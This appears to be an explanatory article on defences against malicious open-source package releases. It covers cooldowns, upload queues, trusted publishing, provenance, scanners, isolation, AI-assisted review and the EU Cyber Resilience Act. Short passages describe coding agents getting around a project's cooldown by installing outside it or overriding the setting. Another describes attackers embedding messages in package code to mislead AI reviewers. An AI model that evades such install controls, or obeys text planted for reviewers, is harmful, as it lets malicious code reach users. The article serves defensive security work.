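A cooldown makes the package manager ignore any version published less than a set time ago and choose an older one. It relies on somebody else discovering a malicious release in the meantime. pnpm 11 waits 24 hours by default, while npm has offered an optional cooldown since February 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default (GitHub, quoted in Willison 2026).

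*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists similar settings for the main Python and Ruby tools, but Nesbitt found neither a setting nor a discussion of one for Maven or Gradle, which Java projects use. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Rust's package manager is adding an optional cooldown setting.

Defaults matter because few projects choose a cooldown themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot before it had a default wait. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown, most often of seven days, and none of the 135 had dropped it completely. The researchers excluded another project whose cooldown had no effect because its developers had written the wrong setting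 name.

#### How long is long enough?

Nesbitt cites a review by the programmer William Woodruff in which eight of ten supply-chain attacks had a window of less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* concludes that a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 11 of 21 well-known incidents, reduced exposure in two and missed eight.

The count of 11 is too high because it includes the attacks on Trivy and two other GitHub build tools, tj-actions and reviewdog. In those attacks, the attackers moved existing tags to malicious code. Projects that used the tags received the code without choosing a new version, so a cooldown on new releases would not have protected them.

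Of the remaining eight blocked attacks, five lasted about five hours or less, so a 24-hour cooldown would have been enough to block them. One of the five is the August 2025 attack on Nx. The survey lists its duration as about a day, but the timeline in *Dependency cooldowns* shows roughly four to five hours.

The survey also lists xz at more than two years, which includes the time the attacker spent gaining trust. The malicious releases were public for 34 days, so a five-week cooldown would have outlasted them. Few teams would wait that long for every update, and the backdoor might have stayed hidden much longer if Andres Freund had not noticed it.

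The next table compares blocking install scripts with cooldowns of two lengths. "Yes" means the protection would have covered a new installation at any time while the malicious release was available.

| Attack | Blocked install scripts | 24-hour cooldown | Seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | No | No | No |
| PyTorch's torchtriton (2022) | No | No | Yes |
| xz (2024) | No | No | No |
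| Nx (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| chalk and debug (September 2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | No | Yes | Yes |
| axios (March 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| openapi-react-query-codegen (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Famous attacks are a biased sample, because more people might notice malicious code in a popular package. Obscure packages can last far longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting provides time but cannot create trust. Sonatype sells a tool that quarantines suspicious releases, but the objection is fair, since a release may go a week without complaints only because nobody examined it.

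#### What if everybody waited?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a cooldown works only because other people install the release immediately and suffer the attack. If everyone waited a week, attacks might be discovered a week later.

Automatic scanners weaken this argument because they can examine releases before anyone is compromised. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido reported the openapi-react-query-codegen attack 18 minutes after the first malicious version appeared, and the malicious versions were gone about three hours after that first release. PkgRadar's *Detection lead time vs. public advisories* says the company flagged malicious npm releases a median of five hours before a public advisory. That figure covers only releases that PkgRadar caught and that later received an advisory, so it can't be used to estimate how many PkgRadar missed. However, users discovered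 the LiteLLM and xz attacks after noticing a frozen laptop and a slow login, and universal cooldowns would probably have delayed both discoveries.

The essay instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for a few days before anyone can install it normally. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time, and the registry could alert all the package's maintainers, who would recognise a release they had not made. Debian already holds most updates for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. npm's hold of 5 to 15 minutes is a very short version of the same idea.

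#### Can an agent avoid the wait?

An upload queue would also cover coding agents wherever they install a package. A cooldown in a project's settings covers only that project, and according to the essay, a single `pip install litellm` outside it would have let the malicious release in. Agents often install tools this way. An agent told to use the latest version can also override the cooldown or add the package to the list of exceptions.

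Protections sometimes fail without anyone switching them off. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Package Manager Trends* that an old version of pnpm ignored the cooldown setting in a compromise of Nx. Nesbitt also says npm 12 stops with an error on an unknown setting, but according to Gooding and npm's changelog, an unknown setting in a settings file normally produces only a warning. An agent may easily miss a warning in a long installation log.

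A company can avoid these problems by making every download pass through its own server. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server that holds new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days it blocked 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of popular tools. If the network also blocks direct access to the registries, an agent cannot avoid the wait by changing its own settings. Tools such as YUL, which steer agents towards the newest release, would need to use the same cutoff.

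### Waiting or patching?

A cooldown is dangerous when it delays a fix for a flaw that attackers can already exploit. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

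By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had found no reports of mass exploitation. A strict seven-day wait would have left a website without the fix until 28 October, at least two days after working attacks appeared.

Many sites get PHP from a Linux distribution, so a cooldown in a language's package manager would not have affected them. But Dependabot's cooldown also covers Docker images, the ready-made software environments that many other sites use to run PHP.

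A simple comparison shows why ordinary updates and urgent fixes need different rules. Let m be the chance that a new release is malicious, F the share of malicious releases that other people catch during the wait, x the chance that the release fixes a serious flaw affecting the program, and E the chance that somebody exploits that flaw during the wait. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, waiting is safer when

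m × F > x × E

Suppose m is one in 100,000, F is 80%, as in Woodruff's review, and E is 0.1%. For a routine update where x is 0.1%, waiting prevents eight times as much harm as it causes. For an announced fix to code that the program uses, x is 1 and waiting causes 125 times as much harm as it prevents. All the values except F are invented, but the gap between the two cases is so large that it would remain even if the values were considerably wrong.

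Several tools therefore treat security fixes differently. Dependabot's security updates ignore the cooldown, and Hex, Elixir's package manager, lifts it when the installed version has a published advisory. npm prints a warning if the cooldown blocks a security fix, which a person or agent then has to notice and act on. All three depend on someone publicly labelling the release as a fix, but maintainers sometimes fix flaws without saying so. An attacker could also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so an exception is safer if it requires an advisory checked by someone other than the maintainer.

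A week's wait is short compared with the time projects usually take to start fixing a vulnerable dependency. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured this delay in Java projects. In its largest group, which had 445 cases, a median of 105 days passed between public disclosure of the flaw and the project's first issue or pull request about it. Only 90 of the 445 started within a week, but once a project started, it made the change within a day. Projects that used Dependabot tended to adopt fixes sooner. For most teams, then, failing to notice a fix is a bigger problem than a cooldown that exempts security updates.

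### Trusted publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing addresses the theft of publishing tokens. Worms such as Shai-Hulud use stolen tokens to spread. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow (a file of automated build instructions) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges that token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The maintainer no longer needs a permanent token that someone could steal. npm also attaches provenance to the release automatically.

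Trusted publishing removes only some of the opportunities for theft. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. In six of them, the attacker had only a publishing token, which trusted publishing could have made unnecessary. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole registry account and could have changed the package's settings.

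Provenance proves where a release came from, but an attacker may control the source or the workflow. All ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The project's release workflow started whenever anyone wrote "npm publish" in a comment on a pull request. It then downloaded the code from that pull request and installed its dependencies, which ran the attacker's install script in a job that had permission to publish. The script used that permission, rather than a stolen password or token, to release the malicious versions under the package's real name.

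A similar failure had affected Red Hat, a large supplier of Linux software, on 1 June. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how an attacker used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches (separate copies of a project's code). The workflow published more than 30 packages containing a worm, all with valid provenance. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker did not use it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another malicious package with valid provenance in September.

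#### The reused repository names

In October 2026, Bloom Security described a flaw in trusted publishing. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm initially recorded only the repository's address (the owner's name and the repository's name). If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old address, add a workflow file with the expected name and publish the package. Bloom's researchers demonstrated the whole attack on a package of their own. The resulting provenance was valid and named a repository at the address npm expected.

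Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with just over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. The flaw affected only packages with no release published from the recorded repository, because npm switched to the permanent number after the first such release. GitHub also retires the addresses of some heavily used repositories, which protected other packages. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but Adebayo does not say that the package was malicious.

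Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that a new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish successfully. npm also rejects publishing requests from workflows triggered by comments, which closes the route used in August.

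Provenance still helps detect releases that an attacker uploads by hand with stolen credentials, if the package normally has a provenance record. Shan's agents almost never looked at such evidence, so a package manager or company server would have to check it automatically. The check would also have to compare the branch and workflow with the expected ones, because every malicious release described here would have passed a test for a valid signature alone.

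### Inventories and vulnerability scanners

A component inventory, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM), is a machine-readable list of the packages and versions in a program. npm can produce one with the command `npm sbom`. When somebody discovers a flaw like Log4Shell, a company with inventories can search them instead of inspecting every system. A vulnerability scanner automates the search.

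Scanners cannot report a flaw before somebody publishes it. Robinson and colleagues found that a median of about 71 months passed between the first release of a vulnerable npm version and publication of the flaw. AI audits like those that found the PHP flaws could shorten this delay, but each discovery also gives users another urgent update to install.

Scanners help even less against malicious packages, because advisories for them rarely arrive in time. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories missed some of the packages in one campaign. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that a cooldown, which is a wait before installing new versions, does nothing about accidental flaws in versions that are already old enough to install. A team therefore needs both a scanner and a cooldown.

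A scanner that runs in the automated build works equally well whether a person or an agent added the package. It is more reliable than asking the agent to check, since the agents in *Setup Complete* installed vulnerable versions even though their models could describe the flaws. But an inventory based on the project's lockfile leaves out the tools, MCP servers and skills that agents install elsewhere on the machine.

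### Isolating installs and credentials

Isolation limits what malicious code can do if it gets past the other protections. A team can install and test packages in a container or virtual machine that holds no publishing credentials, cannot read the developer's personal files and can connect only to a few approved addresses. A worm that runs there can steal little and cannot easily send out what it steals.

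The openapi-react-query-codegen workflow installed a stranger's code in the same job that had permission to publish. Separate jobs for building and publishing would have kept the install script from getting that permission. The comment could still have made the workflow publish the attacker's code as a preview, so the maintainer was right to remove that trigger too.

npm is also reducing what stolen tokens can do. Gooding reports that from around January 2027, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a release directly. They will only be able to prepare one, which a person must then approve with a second factor. People approve far too many routine requests, as Anthropic's experiment showed, but a request to publish a release that nobody on the team has prepared should look strange. This would block much of the automatic spread that made Shai-Hulud possible.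 It would not have stopped the first ChainDrop release, which came from keyv's own release system.

A properly configured container prevents an agent from giving itself access to the rest of the machine. But agents are more useful with more access, so people are tempted to give them real credentials. Isolation during installation also does little once the program is in use, because some programs need secrets to work. LiteLLM needs keys for AI services, and Copay's app needed its customers' Bitcoin keys.

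### Review by people and by AI

Nobody can read every release, so registries and security companies use programs to choose which ones people should examine. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested an automatic detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. On an average day, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so more than half of its warnings were correct. PyPI's staff could check those warnings in a few minutes a day.

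Because malicious packages are so rare, the detector has to be set strictly to keep false alarms low. The researchers chose a setting that would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless packages. At 10%, the detector would raise about 250 false alarms a day across PyPI. A software company that used the detector to monitor only the 1,596 packages it had adopted could manage the 10% setting, which gave it 1.24 false alarms a day. These counts do not include the malicious packages the detector missed at either setting.

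Deeper analysis is also becoming practical. The system in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* averaged 34 seconds per package, so a single copy could just keep up with 2,500 packages a day. The researchers reported 219 new malicious packages to PyPI, which confirmed and removed them all. Language models can also explain what suspicious code does, and *CHASE* uses several AI agents to do this.

Automatic review has the same weakness as an agent that reads a project's instructions, because the attacker writes the text that both read. The attacker can include messages to mislead an AI reviewer. The attacker can also encrypt the malicious code so that a scanner finds nothing wrong, as in the PyPI campaign that began in September 2026. Review works best with a delay, such as a cooldown or upload queue, that gives scanners time to finish before the code reaches anyone.

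*npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) describes a new PyPI rule that freezes older releases, so an attacker can no longer add a malicious file to a version that people have already checked.

### Who has a legal duty to act?

Open-source licences normally disclaim responsibility for faults, so a company that uses a free package usually cannot require its maintainer to fix them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) places most of its duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU under their own name. Unpaid maintainers who do not sell their software are generally exempt. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects have lighter duties and cannot be fined under the Act.

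Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also send a final report, which is due within 14 days of a fix being available for a flaw and within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products on sale before the rules began.

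An incident counts as severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into a product. A manufacturer that shipped a compromised dependency, as Copay did in 2018, would probably have to report it. An exploited flaw in a product must be reported even if the faulty code came from a package the manufacturer never chose directly. The Act makes no exception for components a coding agent selected.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take due care when they choose outside components, including free ones, and tell a component's maintainer about any flaw they find in it. They will also need an inventory of each product's components, but the Act requires it to cover only top-level dependencies. Such an inventory would have missed most cases of Log4Shell, because Log4j was usually several steps down the dependency tree. A manufacturer that wants to meet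 the 24-hour deadline will need a more complete inventory.
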